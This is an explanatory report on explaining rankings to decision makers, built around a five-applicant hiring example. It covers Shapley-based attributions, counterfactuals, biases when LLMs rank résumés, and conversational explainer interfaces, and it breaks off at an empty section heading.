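# Conversational explanation of rankings: how it works, what decision makers can check, and whether it improves oversight

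## How a ranking becomes a decision

A ranking puts candidates in order so that someone can act on the ones near the top. Employers rank applicants because they cannot interview all of them, caseworkers rank households for emergency housing, and triage nurses rank patients in a waiting room. Software now produces some of these rankings. The decision maker sees a list of names, often with a number beside each, and must decide how closely to follow it.

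A conversational explainer is an interface that answers this person's typed questions about the model that produced the list, either through a menu of fixed questions or through a language model that accepts free text. This report covers how such an interface produces its answers, what those answers let a user check, and whether they improve decisions. Most experiments on decisions have tested explanations of single predictions, not of rankings, so the differences between the two matter.

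### Five applicants, two interviews

Suppose a firm has five applicants for one job and time to interview two. It has rated each applicant from 0 to 10 on a test, on experience and on references. These ratings are the features, the facts about a candidate that enter the calculation. Each feature carries a weight, which fixes how much one point on it counts:

score = 0.5 × test + 0.3 × experience + 0.2 × references

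| Position | Applicant | Test | Experience | References | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 9 | 6 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 2 | Ben | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.1 |
| 3 | Chloe | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7.0 |
| 4 | Dev | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| 5 | Eva | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |

The formula and the sorting together form a ranker, which takes a set of candidates and returns them in order. A candidate's score is the number the ranker computes from that candidate's file alone (for Ana, 4.5 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 7.3). A candidate's position is their place in that order, and computing it requires everyone's file. The firm advances nobody below the cutoff, which here falls between second and third place. Chloe misses it by 0.1.

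The recruiter who chooses from this list is the decision maker. Chloe is a ranked person, someone whose position in the list can affect whether she is chosen, and she may never see the list.

A recruiter looking at the table would probably ask first why Ben gets the interview and Chloe does not. Ben's two extra points for experience add 0.6 to his score, Chloe's extra point on the test adds 0.5 to hers, and their references are equal, so Ben leads by 0.1. A single point on any of the three features changes a score by more than that, so the ratings are too coarse to support much confidence in the order of these two. The order also depends on the exact weights. If references keep their weight of 0.2 and the firm moves a little weight from experience to the test, Chloe passes Ben as soon as experience counts for less than about 0.27. It is hard to think of a reason for choosing 0.30 that would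 not support 0.26 equally well.

The recruiter might also ask whether the data are right. If Ben's experience deserved a 7 instead of an 8, his score would be 6.8 and he would fall to fourth, behind Chloe and Dev. The formula can't show whether the 8 was correct, so someone has to read Ben's CV to find out.

### Formula, trained model, language model

*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for explaining rankings, uses the term score-based for rankers like the firm's, which sort candidates on a score that usually comes from a simple formula. Anyone who has the formula and the data can recompute the result, but they may still not see which feature decided the order. The paper gives an example with eight college applicants and a formula that weights grade average at 0.4, SAT score at 0.4 and an essay at 0.2. Sorting the applicants on the essay alone returns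 the same top four in the same order. This happens because grade average and SAT score add up to 9 for each of the first six applicants, so 80% of the weight is on features that don't affect their order, and only the essay separates them. Similarly, Ben, Chloe and Dev in the five-applicant list all have a 6 for references, so references don't affect the order of those three, whatever weight the firm gives that feature.

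In learning to rank, developers train a model on examples of preferred and less preferred candidates instead of writing a formula, and the model then ranks new candidates. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes one such model, which Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has used since 2023. The model predicts how well the text of a CV matches the text of a job advertisement, and recruiters see the 100 best-scoring candidates for each job from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. It has no weights for test scores or experience that a recruiter could dispute. The meaning of the score also depends on the training examples, which came from the feedback of candidates whom recruiters had contacted about jobs. Jobindex does not know whether employers went on to hire these candidates. A high score therefore predicts the sort of match that candidates welcomed, which is not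 necessarily the same as predicting good work.

Organisations can also skip the training and give a general-purpose large language model the job description, the résumés and an instruction to judge them. They usually don't state any weights. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the implicit ones. Working at the freelance marketplace Malt, they generated 10,800 artificial profiles of software developers whose attributes varied independently, paired each with 16 project descriptions, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the chance of hiring on a scale of 10. A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, so a language model can behave much like a formula even when nobody has written one. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points and having no track record on the platform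 lowered it by 1.2, while names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made almost no difference on average.

Those weights did not carry over to ranking. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model order three profiles side by side, the match in skills became by far the most influential feature, experience and reputation lost much of their weight, and gender, ethnic origin and education gained some. They consider this result preliminary, and it concerns one model. It is still a good reason not to explain a ranked list with weights estimated from scoring profiles one at a time.

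A larger test shows more clearly how much the form of the request matters. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open-weight models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for the judgment in six forms: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and an ordering of four. They built the résumés so that they knew which one in a pair was stronger. Scores out of 100 best reflected added or removed qualifications. Yes-or-no answers missed many of these changes. For one software job, deleting three required skills lowered a model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the same model still shortlisted every version when asked for a yes or no.

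Comparisons had a different weakness, which was sensitivity to order. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. In groups of four, the strongest résumé was most likely to be picked when it came last. A recruiter who pastes in the five files alphabetically may therefore help Eva and hurt Ana for reasons unrelated to their qualifications. Scores avoid this problem, but the same score can mean different things in different models. The score that best separated a model's own yeses from its noes was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so a 65 could correspond to an interview with the first model and a rejection with the other two.

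Another way to rank applicants with a language model is to ask it only to compare pairs, then combine its answers into an order. The answers can be circular, with Ben over Chloe, Chloe over Dev, and Dev over Ben. A scoring formula cannot produce this, because numerical scores can always be put in order. Statisticians measure the problem with the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of circular triples to the largest number possible. Five applicants form ten triples, of which at most five can be circular, so one circular triple lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.8.

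Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, applied this measure to three small open models that compared households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department. A standard statistical model of comparisons implies that circles should become rare as the list grows, since most pairs are then far apart and easy to judge. In the data, their share stayed about the same. Having fewer circles also didn't mean having more stable results. The Llama model had the fewest circles on all four datasets, but the Qwen model's rankings changed least from one run to the next. These models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and the tasks were not hiring, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for larger models that screen résumés. But whatever the model's size, when the answers run in a circle, the method of combining them settles somebody's position, and an explanation that credits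 the person's merits would be false.

Real systems can mix these approaches. *ConFit v3* (2026) describes a system in which an embedding model can sort tens of thousands of résumés by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A language model then reorders the top 20. The language model therefore determines which résumé places third and which places fourth, but the embedding model determines which résumés reach the top 20. An explainer attached only to the language model could not explain why a résumé placed 21st.

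### What changes when the output is a list

Explaining a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay, usually means finding which facts about that case decided it. Explaining a candidate's position in a ranking also requires facts about the other candidates. Pliatsika and colleagues point out that a feature can change a candidate's score without changing their position. If Eva's references rise from 9 to 10, her score goes to 5.7 and she is still last. A position can also change when the score doesn't. Correcting Ben's file would win Chloe an interview without any change in her own file. Methods for explaining single predictions include attributions, which divide a score among the features, and counterfactuals, which name a change that would alter the outcome. If applied only to the score, both can fail to explain the position.

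Scarcity also ties the decisions about applicants together. A bank with a fixed standard can approve two similar borrowers, or neither. The firm has only two interviews, so if Chloe gets one, Ben doesn't, and anyone who defends one decision has to defend the other. The score needed for an interview depends on who else applies. Chloe would need more than 7.1 today, but if a sixth applicant arrived with a 7.2, Ben would lose his place and Chloe would need more than 7.2.

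### Who asks, and who decides

People use rankings for different tasks, and an explanation that suits one person may be useless to another. *A Design Space for Explainable Ranking and Ranking Models* (Al Hazwani, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) lists eight ways that explanations of rankings vary. They differ in how many candidates and how many features they cover, whether those features are numbers or categories, and how far they summarise the features' values. They also differ in whether they lead with text, candidates or features, whether they explain one result or the whole model, and whether they require access to the model's internals. The last difference is whether the model can be understood directly or needs a second, simpler model to approximate it.

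They then place three groups of users in this scheme. End users, such as the recruiter who asks about Chloe, make decisions with a ranking and want to know why a candidate is in a particular position. Data analysts look for general patterns across many candidates. An analyst at the same firm might ask whether references have affected any interview list in the past year. Model developers want to know how the mechanism works in detail so that they can find faults, such as the software treating a missing reference as a zero. A chart of average feature effects would suit the analyst but would not answer the recruiter's question about Chloe.

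The scheme is based on the literature and a study of ranking applications, not on experiments with users, and in 2022 Al Hazwani and colleagues could find only four existing explainers to place in it. It has no group for people who are ranked, such as Chloe. Her questions overlap with the recruiter's, but she would also want to know what she could do differently next time. The scheme also doesn't cover dialogue, as the paper leaves interaction with the user to future work.

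The recruiter's need for explanation also depends on how the firm divides the work between person and software. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) defines a human in the loop as someone who influences every decision the system takes part in, and a human on the loop as someone who supervises and steps in only when necessary. A recruiter who reads the files and chooses two applicants is in the loop. If the software sends the two invitations by itself and a manager checks the month's results for anything odd, the manager is on the loop. The recruiter needs answers about Ben and Chloe, while the manager needs to see patterns across many lists, as an analyst does, and may never ask about a single applicant.

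Jobindex is a large-scale example of the first arrangement. Its recruiters see the model's 100 candidates at the start of each job but may ignore them, and they did so on 21,695 of 58,765 jobs. On average, they view about 106 CVs and contact about 23 people per job. Kaya and Bogers class this as human in the loop because recruiters take part from reading the advertisement to the last manual search and are responsible for whom they contact.

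Human oversight, which some laws on AI require, means that a person can understand, question and overrule an automated output, and does so where needed. Methnani and colleagues note that someone may be part of the process without the information to influence it sensibly, or without control over the part that matters. The cutoff makes this easy to overlook. A recruiter who opens only the top two files decides about Ana and Ben, but the ranking has in effect already ruled out the other three. Jobindex's recruiters can still find a CV that the model left out by searching the database themselves. But if a firm's software displays only the candidates above the cutoff, the recruiter never sees Chloe's name and so has no occasion to ask why she came third.

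## Explaining a position in a ranking

One more point on the test adds 0.5 to any applicant's score, but the effect on their position depends on how close the other applicants' scores are. Dev's score would rise to 7.4, moving him from fourth place to first. Eva's would rise to 6.0, and she would still be last. An explanation of the score correctly treats the extra point as equal for both applicants, but it doesn't show that only Dev's position would change.

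In real rankings, the explanation of a score can differ greatly from the explanation of a position. CS Rankings orders 189 American computer science departments by how much their staff publish in AI, systems, theory and interdisciplinary work. Pliatsika and colleagues explained both the score (3.941) and the position (34th) of Texas A&M. Interdisciplinary work contributed most to the score, and theory counted against it. Systems contributed most to the position, and even theory helped a little. The researchers conclude that the department should work on interdisciplinary research and AI to raise its score, but on systems to raise its position.

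This is partly because a few top departments have very high scores that pull up the average, leaving more than 70% of departments below it. When the explanation compares a department with the average score, all four areas start to count as negative at around 61st place, which is still in the top third. With the average position as the baseline, this happens only at around 131st.

### Dividing a result among the features

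Both explanations of Texas A&M use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint profit among the players who earned it. In an explanation the features are the players, and the profit is whatever result needs explaining. The difficulty is that a feature's effect can depend on which other features are already in play. Shapley's solution is to bring the features in one at a time, record how much the result changes when each one arrives, and average those changes over every possible order of arrival. For a feature i this gives

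φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs through every set of features that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the result when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when i is first, 1/3 when i is last, and 1/6 for each of the two sets S that contain one other feature.

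*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only this method of attribution combines. The contributions add up to the difference between this candidate's result and the average result. Features that play the same role get the same contribution. A feature that never affects the output gets zero, at least in the most common variant of the method. If the result is a sum of two parts, a feature's contribution to the result is the sum of its contributions to the parts.

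These properties leave open what v(S) should be. Someone has to choose which result to explain and how to handle the features outside S. A ranker can't score a file with, for example, the experience rating missing, so the usual approach is to fill in values from other candidates.

In a weighted sum such as the firm's formula, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between the applicant's rating and the average rating. The five applicants average 7 on the test, 6.6 on experience and 6.4 on references, and their average score is 6.76. Ben's test score of 7 is exactly average, so it contributes 0. His experience contributes 0.3 × 1.4 = +0.42, and his references contribute 0.2 × −0.4 = −0.08. Adding these contributions to the average score of 6.76 gives Ben's score of 7.1.

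### Ben's position, step by step

ShaRP, the method of Pliatsika and colleagues, applies the same idea to a position. It can explain a candidate's score, position or presence among the top k candidates, or the order of two candidates. To explain Ben's position, ShaRP builds hybrid candidates that combine some of his ratings with the remaining ratings from another applicant's row. It then replaces Ben in the list with each hybrid and records the hybrid's position.

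Suppose Ben keeps his test and references but takes his experience from someone else. With Dev's 9 he would score 7.4 and come first. With Eva's 4 he would score 5.9 and come fourth, and with the 6 that Ana and Chloe both have he would score 6.5 and also come fourth. His own 8 leaves him second. The average of these five positions is 3.0. Repeating this for every set of features that Ben could keep, and counting a position as one plus the number of strictly higher scores, gives eight averages:

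| Ratings that Ben keeps | Average position |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| Test | 3.0 |
| Experience | 2.4 |
| References | 2.6 |
| Test and experience | 2.0 |
| Test and references | 3.0 |
| Experience and references | 2.4 |
| All three | 2.0 |

The formula now gives the contribution of experience. Adding experience first leaves Ben's average place at 2.4. Adding it after the test alone improves the average from 3.0 to 2.0, a gain of one place, and adding it after the references alone gains 0.2 places. Adding it last also gains one place. Weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these gains add up to 0.53. The same calculation gives −0.07 each for the test and the references, so each makes Ben's place slightly worse. The three contributions add up to 0.4, the difference between his expected place of 2.4 and his actual place of 2.

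Ben's test result hurts his position even though it contributed nothing to his score. His 7 is exactly average, so the points he would gain with Ana's or Chloe's result balance the points he would lose with Dev's or Eva's. The places he would gain and lose don't balance, because a higher score moves him up only if he passes somebody, which depends on his other ratings.

Explaining Ben's interview instead of his position changes the signs of the contributions from test and references. Three of the five complete rows that could stand in for Ben's would land in the top two, so his expected chance of an interview is 60%, while his actual result is 100%. Experience accounts for 27 of the 40 percentage points between them, and test and references for about 7 each, both now in his favour. For example, with his own test and experience, Ben would fall to third if he had Ana's references and rise to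 first if he had Eva's. These changes cancel out when the result is his position. But he would lose the interview if he fell to third and gain nothing by rising to first, because he already has an interview. A recruiter who asks why Ben is second should therefore get a different answer from one who asks why he has an interview.

The one difference between this calculation and the published method is that ShaRP leaves the explained person's own row out of the replacements. Ben would then start from an expected position of 2.5, and every contribution would be a quarter larger, with experience at 0.67. The difference is visible in a shortlist of five but would be too small to notice in a list of thousands.

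The procedure needs only a ranker's inputs and outputs, so it also works on trained models without readable weights. Pliatsika and colleagues tried it on rankers trained on simulated hiring records for a moving company. In those records, black applicants had lower qualification scores than white applicants, although they could lift about as much. One trained ranker ignored sex, but in much of the list race raised applicants by roughly 400 places out of 2,000. Race was still an important feature after the researchers corrected the training data with a published fairness method. Explaining one applicant's position can't establish such a pattern, so they explained the positions of 100 applicants from all parts of the ranking.

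Calculation time limits exact explanations in practice, because each additional feature doubles the number of feature sets to try. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. On a ranking of 3,546 people with ten features, ShaRP took more than half an hour to explain one person's position exactly. Using 20 sampled replacements instead of everyone, and reusing earlier model outputs, cut this to about nine seconds with almost no loss of accuracy.

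### Testing the explanations

Pliatsika and colleagues evaluate explanations in three ways, one of which is fidelity. It measures how closely the contributions add up to the actual result, with 1 as a perfect match. For Texas A&M, the four contributions to the position sum to a gain of 60.96 places from the expected position of 94.5, which gives a position of 33.54. The true position is 34, so the error is less than half a place in a list of 189, and the fidelity is 0.998.

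High fidelity is necessary but easy to reach. Exact Shapley values add up by construction, whichever candidates supplied the replacements. Ben's explanation has perfect fidelity whether or not his own row is included, so fidelity can't help anyone choose between the two versions. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods that explain only scores, also do well when the score is the result to reproduce. SHAP estimates Shapley values for a model's predictions, and LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single case. On six datasets, SHAP's average fidelity was between 0.97 and 1.00 and LIME's was between 0.94 and 0.98.

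In the paper, sensitivity compares the explanations of similar candidates. Two departments with similar publication records and neighbouring positions should get similar explanations. On CS Rankings, only the methods built around positions showed this pattern. SHAP gave nearly identical explanations to departments with similar features even when their positions were far apart. This is good evidence against using SHAP to explain a position, though not against SHAP itself. When Pliatsika and colleagues set out to explain the score instead, the explanations of scores fitted better.

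The third measure, agreement, compares the explanations that two methods give for the same candidate. The score and position explanations of Texas A&M order the four areas differently, with three of the six pairs reversed. Across all the datasets, explanations varied considerably from method to method. Even variants of one method, which uses only the five to ten candidates directly above and below the one being explained, gave inconsistent explanations.

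None of these measures involves a reader, so the researchers also recruited 13 people at their university, mostly doctoral students and postdocs. Seven received explanations of positions and six received explanations of scores, and everyone answered the same 22 questions about CS Rankings. The position group got 73% right and the score group 67%. The position group's advantage was largest on questions about why one department ranked above another (57% against 36%), but it did worse on questions about trends across the list (43% against 54%). The overall difference could easily be due to chance with so few people, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The low scores on comparing two departments are more striking, since the participants were academics, many already familiar with explanation methods, and the bar charts they read were made for that purpose.

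### Explaining the whole list

ShaRP explains one candidate at a time, but the recruiter might ask what determined the order of all five applicants. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) point out in *RankingSHAP* that the output is then a series of decisions about who goes above whom, with no single number to divide among the features. Their method creates one by hiding a feature (giving every candidate the same value for it), having the model rank the candidates again, and measuring how similar the new order is to the original. They suggest Kendall's tau as one possible measure, which compares two orders pair by pair and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.

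With the firm's formula, hiding a feature in this way removes it from the comparison, because everyone gets the same number of points for it. Ranking by the test alone gives the original list with only Ben and Chloe swapped, and a tau of 0.8. Experience alone gives 0.1, and references alone give −0.7, since Eva has the best references and Ana the worst. (A tied pair counts as 0.) Across all combinations of features, the Shapley values are +1.07 for the test, +0.27 for experience and −0.33 for references, which add up to 1. The test therefore contributed most to the order of the list, although experience contributed most to Ben's second place. If a recruiter asks about Ben and gets the explanation of the list, it will be correct but will mislead the recruiter about why Ben is second.

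For an auditor, the whole-list view may be better. Heuss and colleagues describe two models for ranking job candidates that both rely heavily on a candidate's university and on whether the candidate meets the job requirements. One model uses the university to adjust for different grading standards, while the other uses it to favour some institutions and penalise others. A method that only lists the most important features would probably list the same two for both models. A method that also measures how much each feature contributes could show that the biased model gives the university more influence than the job requirements.

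*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2025) also explains the order of a whole list. It sets out the properties that any attribution for rankings should have and extends the Shapley value to meet them. Like RankingSHAP, the method alters all the items together, but it scores the resulting order by how well it places the items most relevant to a query near the top. This suits search engines, where some documents answer a query better than others. Pliatsika and colleagues object that neither whole-list method can explain an individual's result, which is what hiring and lending require.

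Chowdhury and colleagues also tested RankSHAP in a user study. Participants used its attributions to put documents in the model's order and to work out which query had produced the list, and the researchers report that the attributions guided them quite effectively in both tasks. The tasks are a sensible check on whether people can use the information in an attribution, because someone who can't read it should do badly. They don't test whether a reader, such as a recruiter, would notice that the order is wrong, because a participant who perfectly reproduces a faulty ranker's order still succeeds at the task.

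### Why Ben and not Chloe

The recruiter originally asked about two people, so a simpler explanation compares Ben directly with Chloe instead of with an average applicant. This pairwise explanation splits his lead into −0.5 from the test, +0.6 from experience and 0 from references.

Pliatsika and colleagues note that explanations with a single reference case are usually hard to justify, because it is seldom clear who would count as a neutral candidate. A question about two people avoids this problem because the second person is the reference. The calculation is also much faster because it doesn't require sampling replacements. For the ranking where an exact explanation of one position took half an hour, a pairwise explanation took under three seconds.

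Their pairwise method uses positions rather than scores and compares a candidate with the average of the pair, so the contributions sum to half the difference in position. In CS Rankings, it explains why Georgia Tech ranks fifth and Stanford sixth. Stanford is ahead in AI, theory and interdisciplinary work, but Georgia Tech's lead in systems outweighs all three. Ben and Chloe are a similar case. If Ben had Chloe's experience, he would score 6.5 and drop to fourth, and if he had her test result, he would score 7.6 and lead the list.

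A pairwise question can also have a counterfactual answer, which names a change that would reverse the order. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) developed a way to produce such answers for recommender systems, which rank films, music or images by what a user liked before. Their answers name entries to remove from the user's history. In one example, *Alien* ranks above *Braveheart* for an invented viewer, but *Braveheart* would have ranked higher if the viewer had not liked *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*. Other science fiction films in the history, such as *Apollo 13*, mattered much less, which a viewer could hardly have guessed from the genre.

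To find such sets, they train a second model to estimate how much each past item supports the higher-ranked recommendation over the lower one. They then remove the items with the highest estimates, a tenth of the history at a time, and rerun the recommender until the two recommendations swap places. In tests on three datasets and two recommenders, their best version found a reversal for 77% to 92% of users, removing an average of 7 to 24 items. One rival method beat it in one of the six tests. Running the recommender confirms each reported reversal, but the search can miss reversals because it tries only the sets that the second model's estimates put first.

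Changing one user's history may not be enough to reverse the order of some pairs. Varasteh and colleagues give the example of *Barbie* and the Iranian art film *A Taste of Cherry*, whose difference in popularity may be too large for any realistic change to overcome. Popular items can also make explanations uninformative, because telling people that their list would look different if they had never liked *Star Wars* or *Titanic* may be true of nearly any pair of films. When the researchers trained the explainer without the most popular 15% of items, the share of users with an explanation fell from 87% to 24% in the worst case. They have not yet tested whether users understand these explanations, and an explanation that lists two dozen films is unlikely to help many people.

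### What Chloe would have to change

Chloe wants to know what would have got her an interview. If all other applicants stay as they are, she needs more than 0.2 extra points on the test, more than a third of a point on experience, or more than half a point on references to pass Ben. If the firm gives only whole points, one more point in any category gets her past him. An extra point on the test would put her first, one on experience would put her level with Ana, and one on references would put her second.

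The test score needs the smallest change because it has the largest weight, but it may not be the easiest for Chloe to change. The formula contains no information about whether a retest is possible or whether a former employer would write a better reference. The counterfactual also assumes that the other applicants' scores stay the same. If Chloe gains 0.3 points in a retest and reaches 7.15, but Dev gains a full point in the same retest, Dev moves into first place, Ana is second, and Chloe is third again.

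Chloe could not have learned any of this from an attribution. Compared with the average applicant, her test adds 0.5 to her score, while her experience subtracts 0.18 and her references subtract 0.08. The test is her strongest feature, but also the one where she needs the smallest improvement. Someone who reads the attribution as advice would tell her to work on her experience. That might be good advice, but the attribution doesn't support it, because it describes how she differs from the other applicants rather than how much she would gain from another point.

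### Why two correct explanations can disagree

Chowdhury and colleagues observe that attributions for rankings often correlate only weakly or contradict each other, and that this confuses users. Heuss and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to methods that use different notions of importance without stating them. The five-applicant list has already given one example, as Ben's test has no effect on his score, worsens his position and helps him get an interview. But explanations can differ even when they all concern his score, because they compare him with different people:

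| Ben compared with | Test | Experience | References | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five applicants | 0 | +0.42 | −0.08 | +0.34 |
| Average of Ana, Chloe and Dev | −0.33 | +0.30 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Chloe | −0.50 | +0.60 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Someone with 0 on everything | +3.50 | +2.40 | +1.20 | +7.10 |

All four rows are arithmetically correct. Using the average of all five applicants makes sense only if they are all relevant comparisons, including Eva, who was never close to an interview. When Ben is compared only with his three real competitors, the test goes from neutral to his main weakness, and his references become a small advantage. So a weak candidate's application can change the explanation of Ben's score, even though his file and the formula stay the same. The comparison with Chloe treats her as the alternative. It answers the recruiter's question well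 but doesn't show how Ben compares with anyone else.

The last row uses a case with zeros everywhere as its reference. Pliatsika and colleagues report that one implementation of SHAP does the same. This reference makes the test Ben's greatest strength, mainly because the test has the largest weight. Nearly every applicant would get a similar explanation, and none of them competes with a person who has zero on everything.

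The comparison group also determines which hybrids the method builds. Taking all the missing ratings from one applicant's row, as in Ben's case, preserves any connection between them. Some methods draw each missing rating separately, which can combine Dev's test with Eva's references. Both approaches mix the borrowed ratings with Ben's own, so the hybrid may describe a person who could not exist. If features are closely related, such as age and years of work, a hybrid's years of work could exceed its age, and the explanation would depend partly on how the ranker scores such a file. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists sensitivity to related features as a known limitation of Shapley-based explanations, along with misleading importance for some kinds of model.

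The alternative is to fill the gaps only from candidates who resemble Ben on the ratings he keeps. This observational variant avoids the impossible hybrids but loses one of the four properties. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* points out that it no longer guarantees a contribution of zero for a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the firm's files also contain each applicant's year of graduation, which the formula ignores. Graduation year helps predict how much experience a person has, so the observational variant can give it part of the credit for Ben's position. A recruiter checking whether the formula uses graduation year would get the wrong answer from this variant and would need the version with the impossible hybrids.

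## From a user's question to a computed answer

A recruiter who types "Why is Ben above Chloe?" has not specified which kind of explanation to compute or whom to use as the comparison, so a conversational explainer has to choose both. It translates the question into a calculation and the result into a sentence. The reply can read well even if either translation is wrong.

### One question, six steps

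The explainer first classifies the recruiter's question as a request to compare two applicants, rather than to account for Ben's position or advise Chloe. It then matches the two names to rows of the firm's data and chooses an operation, here a pairwise explanation of the scores. Running this on the ranker gives −0.5 for the test, +0.6 for experience and 0 for references. The explainer puts these numbers into words: Ben leads by 0.1 because his extra experience slightly outweighs Chloe's better test. Finally, it stores the names and the operation so the recruiter can follow up with "And Dev?".

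| Step | A possible error | Would the recruiter notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the request | It explains why Ben is second | Probably, because Chloe is missing from the reply |
| Identify the candidates | It uses another Ben, from an earlier vacancy | Only if the reply includes his ratings or the job |
| Choose an operation | It names the feature with the largest weight, the test | Only by looking up the test results, which favour Chloe |
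| Run it on the ranker | It uses a file that someone has edited since the ranking, with a 7 for Ben's references | Probably not: Ben still leads, by 0.3 instead of 0.1 |
| Put the result into words | It mentions experience and leaves out the test | Only if the numbers stand beside the words |
| Keep the context | It takes "And Dev?" to be about Chloe and Dev | Only if the reply repeats both names |

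The last error is easy to miss. Ben leads Dev by 0.2, with +0.5 from the test and −0.3 from experience. Chloe leads Dev by 0.1, with +1.0 from the test and −0.9 from experience. In both cases a higher test score outweighs Dev's greater experience, so a reply without names or numbers would fit either question.

An explainer can expose several of these errors by starting each reply with its interpretation of the question, including both names and the job. This does little to reveal an unsuitable operation or an outdated file. To catch those, someone has to compare the numbers in the reply with the ranking as it was when the firm used it.

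### Menus and parsers

The simplest design is a menu. The recruiter clicks on "Compare two applicants" and picks Ben and Chloe from a list, so the software has no language to interpret. Developers choose the operations and the wording beforehand and can test every combination. But a menu covers only the questions they thought of, and a recruiter who wonders whether references have affected any interview list this year may have no way to ask. Some interfaces therefore combine a menu with typed questions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a chat with suggested questions to click on and a field for typing other questions. The system also tells users when a question goes beyond what the explanation can support.

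A parser converts the user's free text into a formal query before anything is computed. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind for models that classify cases in a table, such as patients with or without diabetes. Suppose a doctor asks how lowering glucose by ten would change the likelihood of diabetes for men older than twenty. The parser writes a query that selects those men, subtracts ten from their glucose values and runs the model again to get new probabilities. The software runs the query and inserts the results into a prepared template.

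The query language has a grammar, which lists the permitted operations and the features and values that each can take. TalkToModel adapts the grammar to each dataset, so the grammar for a table with only age and income permits no query about glucose. To train the parser, the researchers wrote questions with blanks and used software to fill them with the dataset's feature names, which typically produced 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries. While the language model writes a query, the system blocks every continuation that the grammar forbids. This guarantees that the query can run, but it may not match the user's question. Two further operations look up the most recent selection and the most recent analysis, so a user can ask a follow-up about "these people".

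To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid crowd workers to rephrase them. After removing poor rewrites, they had 146 to 200 questions per dataset. Their best model, a fine-tuned T5, produced exactly the right query for 64% to 77% of them. Reusing the query of the most similar training question worked for 8% to 22%. When a question needed a combination of operations that was missing from the training data, the T5's accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%. Some queries counted as errors might still return the right answer, since the same request can be written in different ways, but many could return a wrong one.

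Slack and colleagues also compared TalkToModel with a dashboard that offered similar functions. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning received ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each interface. The healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions with TalkToModel, and 92% of those answers were right. With the dashboard, they answered 75%, and 66% of those answers were right. If unanswered questions count as wrong, they got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The trained group made no errors on the questions they answered with TalkToModel. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

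The gap is large, but much of it comes from having to find the right screen in the dashboard. Nearly half of the dashboard errors occurred on two questions about the most important features for one patient, which required opening a tab, selecting the patient and sorting the features. In the conversation, participants could type a question instead. The researchers chose questions that both interfaces could answer, and none of them were about whether a prediction was wrong. The results are therefore good evidence that people retrieve facts about a model faster and more accurately by asking for them, but not evidence that they make better decisions with those facts. Only 7 of the 13 trained participants thought they would be more likely to use the conversation than the dashboard in future, and one wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data themselves.

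TalkToModel has no operation that answers the recruiter's question directly. It can list the features that matter most for one case, find a change that would flip a prediction, or describe the model's typical errors, but it has no command for giving a candidate's position or comparing two candidates. The recruiter could ask about Ben and Chloe separately and subtract one explanation from the other themselves. This works with the firm's formula because the average applicant cancels out, leaving the pairwise explanation. In a model where one feature changes the effect of another, subtraction may not give the same result as a direct comparison.

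Parsing gets harder as the number of operations grows, because there are more operations to confuse with one another. *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) provides 1,179 questions with their correct queries, covering 31 operations for explaining language models. Seven of the operations need several details, such as the case, the number of features and the explanation method. On a separate test set, reusing the query from the most similar known question was correct 44% of the time. The best result, 94%, came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model identified the main operation and then filled in the details, and software checked the resulting query against a template. Without the check, the same model reached 68%.

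Even so, none of the seven models correctly parsed "Top 3 important features for id 3!" with any method. The first 3 is a number of features and the second identifies a case. Questions about rankings often repeat a number in this way. In "Would 2 more points put Chloe in the top 2?", the first 2 is a change in a rating and the second is a cutoff. Language models have improved since 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But Wang and colleagues did not include requests that combine several operations, and none of their main operations compares two cases, so a high score on this test would not show that a model can parse the recruiter's question.

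### Conversational systems built for rankings

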